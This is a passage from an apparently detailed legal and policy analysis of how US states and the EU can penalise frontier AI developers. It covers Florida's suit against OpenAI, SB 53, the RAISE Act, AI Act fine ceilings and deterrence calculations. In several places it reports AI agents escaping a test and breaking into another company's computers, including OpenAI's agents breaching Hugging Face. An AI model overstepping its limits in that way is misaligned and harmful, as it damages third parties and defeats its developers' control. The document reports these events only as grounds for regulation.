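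Florida's lawyers argued that OpenAI's leaders had themselves publicly called for restraint: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." OpenAI had recently announced a pause in training its most capable models. Its spokesperson told Walker and Lotz (*Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026) that the company wanted to work with states on policies covering the whole industry, "not just one company". No ruling on Florida's request had been publicly reported by early December.

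### California's 2025 agreement with OpenAI

California obtained commitments from OpenAI without suing. A nonprofit has controlled OpenAI since its founding, and California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. When OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company, it needed the attorneys general of California and of Delaware, where it is incorporated, not to oppose the change.

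California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated OpenAI for about a year and a half and negotiated with it at length. According to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), OpenAI made concessions to ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose and that it gives priority to safety, and it committed to remain in California. The two sides put the terms in a memorandum of understanding, which keeps a safety and security committee under the nonprofit, with authority to hold back the release of a model. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the for-profit company's board meetings as an observer.

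OpenAI had a strong reason to agree. According to Florida's complaint, half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese company SoftBank depended on OpenAI removing its limit on investors' profits by early 2026. A lawsuit from either state could have delayed the restructuring past that date, even if the state eventually lost.

The agreement gives California continuing leverage over OpenAI. If the company overrode the safety committee, the attorney general could argue that it had broken its commitments to the state as well as its duties to the charity. These commitments cover how OpenAI makes decisions, which SB 53 mostly leaves to the developer. But they do not give state officials a right to test models, and California's bargaining position was unusual. No charity controls Google or Anthropic, so the state could not obtain the same commitments from them in the same way. OpenAI has also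 completed its restructuring, so the state can no longer threaten to delay it.

### Whether general law fits the risks

Legislatures and courts developed these powers for other problems, and the powers may fit AI badly. Most of Florida's original complaint concerns people who used ChatGPT, and it describes suicides, shootings, emotional dependence and bad tax advice. Consumer law is well suited to such harms because a company sold something to a person and made claims about it. When an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers, there is no obvious consumer. To obtain its injunction, Florida has to connect events like these to unfair trade or a public hazard in Florida, and persuade a county judge that state law can govern how a company in California develops its models.

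Product liability raises a more basic problem because, as The Next Web points out, the law grew up around physical goods, whereas a chatbot's output changes with every conversation. In private lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI has already argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in one of those cases the company also said it could not have known what the gunman planned. Another dispute is whether constitutional free speech protection covers a chatbot's answers. A victim's widow has told the court that it cannot shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

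Courts have also disagreed about how far public nuisance extends. Supporters can point to the lead paint case and to the many settlements over opioid painkillers, where states blamed companies for how they marketed a dangerous product. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a nuisance judgment against the drug maker Johnson & Johnson. It held that nuisance law did not cover making and selling a lawful product, and a developer would rely on that reasoning.

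Even where the law applies, the state has to prove its case. Florida's complaint relies heavily on news reports, published studies and allegations from other lawsuits, which will not be enough to win at trial. For the negligence claims, the state must show that OpenAI's carelessness caused the harm, and OpenAI can argue that many other things influence a troubled teenager or a violent student. The Commission, by contrast, can fine a provider without proving harm.

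Defenders of the states have a good reply to part of this. A claim that a company deceived the public depends on what it said and what it knew, and courts have handled such claims for generations. If a developer announces that a model is safe while its own tests show serious problems, a judge can call that misleading without a new theory of AI. California's "unlawful" branch is simpler still, since the state can point to a breach of a specific duty, such as those in SB 53, and does not have to prove that anyone suffered harm. The new statutes and the older laws are therefore more useful together than alone. A lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 may show how well state law handles harm from a developer's own agents. It alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026) in *California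 sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

### Time and access to models

Lawsuits of this size often take years. The lead paint case began in 2000 and ended with a settlement in 2019. Florida and OpenAI needed more than three months just to establish that the case belonged in state court. A final judgment might arrive several model generations after the conduct that prompted the suit, a problem critics also see in the EU's procedure.

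Emergency orders can be much faster. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions. About a week later a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

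But the order covered only one account, which OpenAI had already suspended, and it still drew objections. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, asked whether a court could likewise shut someone out of a Gmail account, and whether it mattered that the user was not a party and so could not defend his free-speech rights. A judge will presumably want much stronger evidence before stopping a company from developing new models.

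The states' most serious disadvantage is their limited access to AI models. The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model with systemic risk even if it does not suspect a violation. No attorney general has a comparable power of routine inspection. A subpoena must be part of an investigation, and it obtains existing records and testimony, which may reveal little if the company never ran the right tests.

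Litigation can narrow the gap. California's discovery rules let a party test or sample electronically stored information as well as copy it, so the state could ask to run its own experiments on a model. The company would object that this was burdensome and would expose trade secrets, and a judge would decide how much to allow. A settlement could go further and give an outside monitor regular access for several years. Either way, the state would first need grounds to investigate or sue, and for a dangerous model those may appear only after something has gone wrong.

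## The view that disclosure laws need only small fines

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a large developer to publish a safety plan, follow it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading people about the risks, but they do not say how safe a model must be. Defenders of the two laws argue that maximum fines of $1 million to $3 million are enough for these duties, because the fines punish a developer for withholding information or breaking a commitment, not for causing a disaster. They add that once the information is public, employees, investors and legislators can act on it.

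### What the penalty clauses cover

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send the state "a compliant document" that the act requires, makes a false or misleading statement that the act prohibits, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework. Because the document has to be compliant, a developer that publishes a framework but skips a required topic also breaks the law.

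The penalty must be "dependent upon the severity of the violation" and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it, not private individuals or city and county prosecutors. The clause sets no minimum, does not specify whether intent matters, and does not define a single violation, so the judge must decide these questions. If a developer owed the state four quarterly summaries and sent none, the attorney general could allege four violations, and the company would presumably argue there was only one.

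A developer can commit any of the four failures without hurting anyone, and hurting someone is not itself one of them. If a model helped a terrorist kill hundreds of people, its developer would owe nothing under section 22757.15 as long as it had followed its framework, described the risks honestly and reported the incident on time. The attorney general would have to rely on the general laws described in the previous section.

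New York's clause covers the same kinds of failure, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster add that the act expressly gives private individuals no right to sue. The clause provides for a suit to recover penalties, so an attorney general seeking an injunction would probably use section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law.

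The new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the whole act, but it can itself impose penalties only over the disclosure statement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. The penalty for breaking this license-like rule is a modest $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year without a filing.

### How the amounts came down

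California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have allowed much larger fines if a model caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. A first offence would have carried a maximum fine of 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and later offences 30 percent, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum fines would have been at least about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought injunctions and punitive damages.

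Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and that it lacked enough evidence. He did not object to the fines, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in 2025. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the bill in July, the penalty was still blank. Amendments then set a maximum of $10 million, with tiers that scaled the penalty to the violation. By September the legislature had cut the maximum to $1 million and dropped the tiers. The committee's staff called the result "much more lenient" than SB 1047 and explained that the bill had been narrowed to meet its opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats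 New York's to Finish Line*, wrote that lobbying by the tech industry had weakened the law.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations, the same sums that SB 1047 would have allowed for the cheapest model it covered. Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the act unless the legislature replaced its whole text with that of California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she and the act's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, reached a compromise that adopted much of California's text, kept some of New York's own provisions, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul had reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI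 Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, so the higher maximum for repeat violations was probably a concession to Bores.

The idea that disclosure duties need only small fines fits New York's history better than California's. New York's original RAISE Act prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Negotiators removed this prohibition and cut the fines in the same deal, so the penalty was reduced along with the duty. California's SB 53 was already a transparency bill when its maximum fine was $10 million. Its main duties changed much less than its fine did, and bargaining with opponents explains the cut better than the idea that disclosure needs only small fines.

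### The case for small fines

The theory comes from a group of experts that Newsom convened after his veto. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), recommended an approach that its supporters call "trust but verify". AI companies know the most about their own models, so they should disclose the risks and their safeguards, and outsiders should check what they say. The report cited the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it, as a cautionary example.

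*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of why a legislature might require only disclosure. AI changes so fast that detailed safety rules may lock in measures that do not work, but doing nothing until the evidence is complete could leave the public unprotected. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence in the meantime. Companies design and publish their own safety practices, the government verifies their claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better laws. If that is the law's purpose, fines only need to be large enough to ensure that companies keep disclosing the information.

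Newsom's office also presented the fine as one tool among several, listing it with whistleblower protection under the heading "Accountability" when he signed SB 53 (Governor of California, 2025). An employee who knows that a company has ignored its framework can tell the attorney general. Journalists, customers and competitors can check the company's conduct against the published framework. Investors may care as well, since a company that plans to sell shares to the public, as OpenAI does, has to disclose serious legal trouble. For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the loss of trust after a finding that it lied about safety could do far more harm than the penalty itself.

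Anthropic, which supported the bill, made a different argument in a letter reproduced in the committee's September analysis. The company wrote that SB 53 would formalise what it and several competitors already did, without the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It worried that competition would tempt companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure. A legal duty on every large developer removes some of that temptation. A law that requires companies to continue their current practices, and that some of them want, should need weaker penalties than one that requires them to change.

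Other parts of the industry thought even $1 million was too much. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that a company might have to pay it for "a possible paperwork error". They wanted the state to pursue only material failures and to give companies at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. SB 53 as enacted has no such grace period. But $1 million is a maximum, and a judge who has to consider severity should impose far less for a clerical mistake. The complaint would be a good argument against a high minimum fine, which neither state has, but it does little to show that the maximum should be low.

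Defenders have a better argument, which is that large fines could make companies' frameworks vaguer. Companies write these frameworks themselves, and the attorney general can later accuse them of breaking any specific promise they include. If a company promises to run a particular test before each release and skips it once, it has violated SB 53, while a competitor that promised only "appropriate testing" probably has not. The larger the fine, the more reason a company's lawyers have to remove specific promises. High penalties could therefore leave the public with less information, which would defeat the purpose of the law.

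This argument is sound, but it applies mainly to one of the four failures, breaking a framework, where a high fine may lead a company to promise less. A high fine for hiding an incident gives it no reason to do so, and statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt anyway. Legislators could have used the tiers they dropped from SB 53 to set a low maximum fine for broken commitments and a much higher one for concealment and deliberate lies.

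### Why critics think the fines are too small

Critics reply that a developer chooses what to promise and, if a promise becomes inconvenient, can break it and treat the fine as a cost of doing business. For the companies these laws cover, $1 million is a very small cost. A watchdog group has already accused OpenAI of departing from its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

Small fines deter even less when violations are hard to detect. A company deciding whether to conceal something will consider the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the probability that the state finds out and wins. If it puts that probability at one in ten, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000. Concealment is hard to detect almost by definition, so a law against it arguably needs larger fines than a law against visible harm. The AI Act sets the same maximum fine for obstruction and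 substantive breaches, which is consistent with this reasoning.

The other pressures on companies are also weaker than the defenders suggest, partly because of the amendments that lowered the fine. Between July and September 2025, the legislature removed a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030. It also removed whistleblower protections for contractors, including outside testers who find problems. Companies no longer have to publish their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally and can instead send the state confidential summaries. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists and investors may never see the reports they would need to put pressure on a company.

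The loss of the audits weakens the defenders' case most, because it removed much of the verification from "trust but verify". Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wrote that transparency is "not sufficient" without other checks, since a developer can disclose only what it knows, and they called outside risk assessment essential. New York's legislators had also dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act before they passed it. Anyone who accepts the experts' argument for disclosure therefore has good reason to be dissatisfied with both laws as enacted.

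Tech Policy Press' *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* criticised the experts for saying nothing substantial about when AI companies should be legally liable, and predicted that this would delay liability legislation. A small fine for poor disclosure is easier to defend if another law makes companies pay for the damage they cause. For now, making them pay depends on courts applying general laws to AI.

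### How the defence changed in 2026

The strongest challenge to SB 53 came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, when California's Office of Emergency Services concluded that the company had not been required to report the incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at an August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. Wiener said that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Bores also called Newsom's veto of that bill a mistake, although he had negotiated New York's smaller fines.

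Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That reply is consistent with the original argument, since the act requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues likewise describe SB 53 as a first step and want others to follow.

Defenders can also point out that the Hugging Face case exposed a gap in what companies must report. A larger fine would not have closed that gap, because a company owes no penalty for failing to report something the law does not cover. OpenAI seemed to see the problem the same way. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that in August the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to strengthen its cybersecurity protections. The reported requests did not include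 higher fines, which OpenAI itself might have to pay.

But the proposals that followed go well beyond disclosure. In November Newsom's administration recommended that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). It also proposed independent testing throughout a model's development and a power to order an emergency shutdown. Newsom had already signed two bills to build up the missing verification. One creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors.

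On 7 December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill to rewrite SB 53 along these lines. Her summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), argues that public accountability "cannot rely simply on the companies' willingness to share information". The bill would place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers, require companies to report incidents like those of the summer within 24 hours, and let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders.

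If AB 1 passes, the main argument for small fines will be much weaker in California. Releasing a model without a required risk assessment, or defying an emergency order, would be more serious than breaking a promise the developer had written for itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a commentary that strongly supports the bill, describes it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". Attorney General Rob Bonta, who has to enforce the present law, is one of the bill's co-sponsors.

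## How much a developer could be made to pay

In 2026, the Commission could fine Anthropic up to about $138 million, or 3 percent of the company's 2025 revenue. That is 138 times the maximum for a single penalty under SB 53, but less than half of the $302 million that California won from Johnson & Johnson in 2022 under consumer laws with a maximum of $2,500 per violation. The statutory maximums alone are therefore a poor guide to what a developer might pay. A European fine would depend on the developer's recent revenue and how much of the ceiling the Commission is willing to use, while a state penalty would depend mostly on how a judge counts violations.

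### The EU ceiling for three developers

The AI Act's percentage cap exceeds its fixed sum once a developer's turnover passes €500 million, or about $585 million at $1.17 to the euro. The state laws set their threshold at $500 million, so a developer with revenue between $500 million and $585 million would count as large in California and New York but still have the fixed sum as its EU ceiling. The percentage sets the ceiling for every larger developer, and the best-known ones have revenue far above both thresholds.

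In 2025, Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion (Dina, *'We must pay Google the difference'*, 2026), OpenAI had $13.07 billion (TechSpot, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, 2026), and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about $403 billion. The table shows 3 percent of each figure and how many state-law violations, each penalised at the maximum, would add up to the same amount. The RAISE Act's maximum is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The last column uses the maximum of $2,500 per violation under California's Unfair Competition Law.

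| Developer | 2025 revenue | EU ceiling | SB 53 violations | RAISE Act violations | Unfair Competition Law violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4.6 billion | $138 million | 138 | 47 | 55,000 |
| OpenAI | $13.07 billion | $392 million | 393 | 132 | 157,000 |
| Alphabet | $403 billion | $12.1 billion | 12,100 | 4,030 | 4.8 million |

The EU figures will soon be out of date. Article 101 refers to turnover "in the preceding financial year". EU competition law has a similar rule, which the courts normally take to mean the last full year before the decision, regardless of when the company broke the law. On that reading, a fine on Anthropic in 2027 would depend on its 2026 revenue. The quarterly figures in *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, add up to $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. If fourth-quarter revenue only matched the third quarter's,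 the total for the year would be about $50 billion and the maximum fine about $1.5 billion, eleven times the present maximum.

OpenAI's ceiling is also rising, but more slowly. Sacra's *OpenAI* gives revenue of $5.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion for the second. If quarterly revenue stayed at the second quarter's level for the rest of the year, the ceiling would roughly double to about $770 million.

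A slow EU investigation of a fast-growing company can increase the maximum fine. SB 53's maximum stays at $1 million however large the developer becomes. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, and about 0.00025 percent for Alphabet.

### Whether the whole group's turnover counts

Article 101 bases the maximum fine on the provider's "annual total worldwide turnover" but does not specify whether this includes parent and sister companies. *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, takes this to mean the turnover of the whole group.

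In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that the ceiling on a GDPR fine may depend on the turnover of a company's entire group, as Pingen (2025) explains in *ECJ*. The case concerned ILVA, a Danish furniture chain that belongs to a much larger group and had kept the data of at least 35,000 former customers for too long. Danish prosecutors had asked for a fine of 1.5 million kroner, taking the group's turnover into account, but the first court counted only ILVA's own turnover and imposed 100,000 kroner. McCann FitzGerald's *Quite the "undertaking"* adds that the actual fine must also reflect the real economic capacity of the company that receives it.

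The GDPR's preamble takes the term "undertaking" from competition law, where a parent and the subsidiaries it controls count as one business. The same reasoning would probably apply to the AI Act, but a company could contest it because Article 101 of the Act does not use the word.

The dispute matters little for Anthropic and OpenAI, because most of their groups' revenue comes from the AI business itself. Google earns nearly all of Alphabet's revenue, so Alphabet's maximum fine would change much only if the Commission treated a small subsidiary as the provider. The dispute matters more for xAI, the developer of the Grok models, because Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX took it over in early 2026. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI, but these investors' revenue would normally be excluded, because under competition-law principles it would count only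 if the investor had decisive influence over the developer.

### How California courts count violations

The Unfair Competition Law does not define what counts as a single violation, so judges have decided case by case. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sales, California's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who heard the company's false claims, no matter how many claims that person heard. Later courts have considered the type of violation, the number of victims and how often a defendant repeated the conduct.

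California's case against Johnson & Johnson shows how large the total can be when penalties are counted per violation. The state sued the company and its subsidiary Ethicon for hiding the risks of pelvic mesh, an implant that can cause chronic pain and other serious complications. In 2020 a San Diego judge counted individual pieces of misleading marketing that had reached doctors and patients in the state, such as brochures and the instructions packed with the devices. The judge found 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of the state's False Advertising Law. Both laws have a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation, and the same brochure could violate both. The judge set the penalty at half the maximum, $1,250 per violation, for a total of about $344 million.

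In 2022 an appeals court cut this penalty by about $42 million, to $302 million. The state had not proved what sales representatives actually said to doctors, so the court threw out the violations based on those conversations and upheld the other 241,630. An attorney general who wants a large total therefore needs evidence of each type of communication and its reach. That evidence should be easier to get from an AI company, because web pages and emails leave better records than sales conversations do.

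Courts sometimes count fewer violations. When California district attorneys sued the online retailer Overstock over misleading price comparisons, the trial judge counted violations by day instead of by customer or page view, and the penalty came to about $6.8 million.

The method of counting violations can matter far more than the amount per violation. Suppose a developer keeps a misleading safety claim on its website for a year and a million Californians read it. At the maximum of $2,500 per violation, the penalty would be $2.5 billion if each reader counts as a violation, but $912,500 if each day does.

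A judge would be unlikely to order the larger sum. Both the federal and California constitutions prohibit excessive fines, and California's Supreme Court has told judges to consider the defendant's culpability, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, the penalties in similar laws and the defendant's ability to pay. Ability to pay does little to help a rich company. In the Johnson & Johnson case, the appeal court noted that the penalty was less than half of 1 percent of the company's net worth.

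### What might count as one violation of SB 53

No court has yet interpreted SB 53's penalty clause, which Public.Law reproduces. The clause applies to a developer that "makes a statement" the act prohibits or "fails to report an incident". The most natural reading is that each prohibited statement and each unreported incident is one violation. An attorney general could cite the Johnson & Johnson case and try to count each reader of a false statement as a separate violation, but at $1 million each, a thousand readers would bring the total to as much as $1 billion. A judge would probably doubt that legislators who had just cut the maximum penalty from $10 million intended this.

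Counting violations by the day would also be hard to justify, because neither SB 53 nor the main penalty clause of the RAISE Act sets a daily penalty. New York's legislature did set one for failing to file a disclosure statement, which suggests that legislators write such a rule when they want it.

Departures from a company's own safety framework are the hardest violations to count. If a developer promises in its framework to run three tests before every release, then skips all three for two models, the state would allege six violations. The developer could argue for two, one per model, or for only one, because a single management decision led to all the skipped tests.

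Even on fairly aggressive assumptions, the state totals are modest. A developer that released six models in a year, made one misleading statement about each, skipped one promised test for each and hid two incidents would commit 14 violations. California could seek up to $14 million and New York up to $40 million, for a total of $54 million. This is 39 percent of Anthropic's present EU ceiling, but less than 4 percent of the ceiling it may have in 2027.

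The New York figure is based on applying the lower $1 million maximum to only the first of the 14 violations. The developer could argue that the higher maximum applies to a violation only if a court has already found an earlier one. If a judge agreed, New York's total maximum would also be $14 million.

If California also sued over the same misleading statements under the Unfair Competition Law, it could rely on decades of cases that count violations by the number of people who received a statement. This would be the attorney general's most realistic way to obtain a very large penalty for a breach of SB 53, although the developer would object that it evades that law's $1 million maximum.

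### What enforcers have obtained in practice

A maximum penalty matters less if the enforcer rarely imposes anything close to it. There are no AI Act fines yet, so the best evidence comes from other laws. The table compares large companies' penalties and settlements with their worldwide revenue in the last full financial year before each penalty or settlement. Euro amounts are converted to dollars at approximate exchange rates from the time.

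| Enforcer and company | Year | Amount | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, Meta (GDPR) | 2023 | €1.2 billion ($1.3 billion) | 1.1% |
| Texas, Meta | 2024 | $1.4 billion | 1.0% |
| Texas, Google | 2025 | $1.375 billion | 0.4% |
| California, Johnson & Johnson | 2022 | $302 million | 0.3% |
| Commission, Google (Digital Markets Act) | 2026 | €890 million ($1.04 billion) | 0.26% |
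| Commission, Apple (Digital Markets Act) | 2025 | €500 million ($570 million) | 0.15% |
| Commission, Meta (Digital Markets Act) | 2025 | €200 million ($230 million) | 0.14% |
| California, Google | 2023 | $93 million | 0.03% |

Texas alone obtained more from Meta than Ireland's data protection regulator did with the largest GDPR fine to date. Both Texas settlements were also larger than any of the three Digital Markets Act fines. That law allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, but the Commission fined each company less than 3 percent of the maximum.

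If the Commission fined AI developers the same share of turnover as it did under the Digital Markets Act, Anthropic would owe roughly $6 million to $12 million on its 2025 revenue and OpenAI $18 million to $34 million. Five violations of the RAISE Act, each fined at the maximum, would cost a developer $13 million. The gap between EU and New York fines is therefore much smaller in this comparison than the gap between their statutory maximums. If the Commission's fines matched the share of turnover that Meta paid in the GDPR case, Anthropic would owe about $50 million and OpenAI about $145 million. These are rough guesses based on a few privacy and competition cases, and the Commission might treat a danger to public safety more severely.

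The Commission's fine against Elon Musk's social network X is a closer precedent, because it punished failures of transparency. In December 2025, after a two-year investigation, the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading users with its paid verification badges, keeping a poor archive of advertisements and giving researchers too little access to data. This was the first fine under the Digital Services Act (Chan 2025, *Elon Musk’s X fined $140 million by EU for breaching digital regulations*).

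The EU's €120 million fine against X was lower than observers expected. The maximum was 6 percent of the group's worldwide revenue, according to the Irish Times' *EU fines Elon Musk’s X €120m for transparency violations* (2025). How close the fine came to that maximum depends heavily on which revenue counts. Analysts put X's own annual revenue at between $2 billion and $3 billion, which would make the maximum $120 million to $180 million and put the fine close to it. The fine was tiny compared with everything Musk controls, but Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) reports that the Commission did not base it on the revenue of his other companies.

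The Commission said it did not use turnover to set X's €120 million fine. Eunews (2025) quotes its explanation that the Digital Services Act requires "proportional fines", not percentage ones. Virkkunen told reporters that the amount reflected the nature of the breaches, their duration and their gravity "in terms of affected EU users", according to Tech Policy Press. Article 101 of the AI Act lists very similar factors. It does not mention a company's financial capacity, which Freshfields includes among the factors for fines on AI systems. If the Commission follows the approach it took with X, two developers that commit the same breach might receive similar fines even if one has thirty times the revenue of the other. However, the requirement that a fine be "dissuasive" is a reason to fine larger companies more, because €120 million would hardly deter Alphabet.

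The Texas results also need caution. The Meta case concerned facial recognition in photographs, and the state's biometric privacy law allows up to $25,000 per violation, ten times the maximum in California's Unfair Competition Law. Millions of Texans used Facebook, so the potential penalty was almost unlimited. Google's settlement covered location tracking, private browsing and biometric data. Neither case reached a judgment, and Meta agreed to pay over five years.

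Other states have settled for much less. In 2023 California settled with Google for $93 million, also over location tracking, and in 2022 40 states shared $391.5 million from the company over similar claims. Texas obtained its large sums because its statute allows unusually high penalties and the state was prepared to litigate alone. An attorney general enforcing SB 53 could also choose to litigate alone, but would not have a statute with such high penalties.

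### When a smaller fine deters more

The critics' point about expected penalties goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who based a theory of punishment on it in 1968. In the theory's simplest form, a violation is worthwhile if the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it.

Suppose a developer could save $2.5 million by hiding a series of safety failures. The Commission would fine it $100 million, but the developer puts the chance of this at 2 percent, so the expected penalty is $2 million and hiding the failures still leaves it $500,000 ahead. New York could obtain at most $28 million for ten violations, but the developer puts the chance of that at 10 percent. This smaller fine would deter it, because the expected penalty of $2.8 million exceeds the savings. For the Commission's expected penalty to match New York's, the developer would have to put the chance of a European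 fine at 2.8 percent or more.

These probabilities are invented, and the result changes if the state can prove only one violation of SB 53. The expected penalty is then at most $1 million, even if the company is certain to be caught. A fine at Anthropic's present EU ceiling would have the same expected value if the chance of receiving it were 1 in 138. For a fine of $12 million, which the Google precedent suggests, the chance would have to be 1 in 12. California would need to prove many violations or use its general laws to make up for the low maximum.

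A developer can gain much more from breaking a safety commitment than the $1 million maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $184 million a day. If skipping a promised test let a company of that size release a model a week early and raised that week's sales by 5 percent, it would gain about $65 million in revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan 2026) reports that Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 19 percent in the second quarter. At that margin, the extra profit would be about $12 million, twelve times the SB 53 maximum. A fine at the present EU ceiling would remove the incentive if the company put the chance of paying it at 9 percent or more. With a ceiling of $1.5 billion, a chance of just under 1 percent would be enough.

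Companies do not weigh penalties this precisely. Executives probably worry less about a penalty that may arrive in five years than about a competitor's launch next month. But some managers care about obeying the law for its own sake, and executives could lose their jobs over a public accusation of lying about safety even if the fine were small. The calculation is most useful for showing how easily a higher chance of a penalty can outweigh a higher maximum, as long as the lower maximum is not too low.

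### Recalls, injunctions and lost business

The cost of an order to withdraw a model depends on the company's European sales. If the EU provided only 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue, losing that market would have cost the company about $18 million a day in the third quarter and passed the present maximum fine in eight days. Removing a single model would cost less because some customers would switch to another of the company's models, though others would switch to a competitor and might not return.

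The developer's costs would also continue while it was off the market. According to the draft prospectus described by Dina, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, and about 80 percent of that was spending it either could not cancel or had to make whether or not it used the capacity. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company told investors.

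State courts can impose comparable costs. The halt to model development that Florida has requested would give competitors time to overtake OpenAI while it kept paying for staff and computing, though its sales would not fall immediately. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*), or about $93 million a day. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of a maximum SB 53 penalty about every 15 minutes.

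Past public nuisance cases give an idea of what abatement can cost. In the lead paint litigation, the trial judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion. An appeal reduced the number of homes covered, and the companies eventually settled for $305 million. The 1998 tobacco settlement was worth more than $200 billion over 25 years. In both cases governments could point to physical harm across a large population, so a developer that had only filed a poor safety report would face nothing similar.

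A developer may also have to bear these costs without help from an insurer. California law prohibits insurance from covering penalties the attorney general wins under the Unfair Competition Law. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors about liabilities its insurance might not cover.

Customers may react before a court does. Nolan reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of nearly $1.7 billion each. Many of its largest customers have no long-term contract, so one could leave after a serious finding against the company. Losing that average amount would be twelve times the present EU ceiling.

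Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so investors can now react every trading day. In its prospectus, the company warned that its views on AI safety might bring "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). At Sacra's valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 1 percent fall in the share price would reduce the company's market value by $15 billion, more than a hundred times the present EU ceiling. Shareholders would bear that loss, and they can sue if the company misled them about its risks.

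A large penalty does not reliably lower a company's share price. In July 2019 the press reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had approved a $5 billion privacy settlement with Facebook, then by far the largest of its kind. Facebook's shares rose that day because investors had expected the settlement and were relieved that it left the company's business largely intact.

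## Whether either enforcer has the staff and skill to investigate

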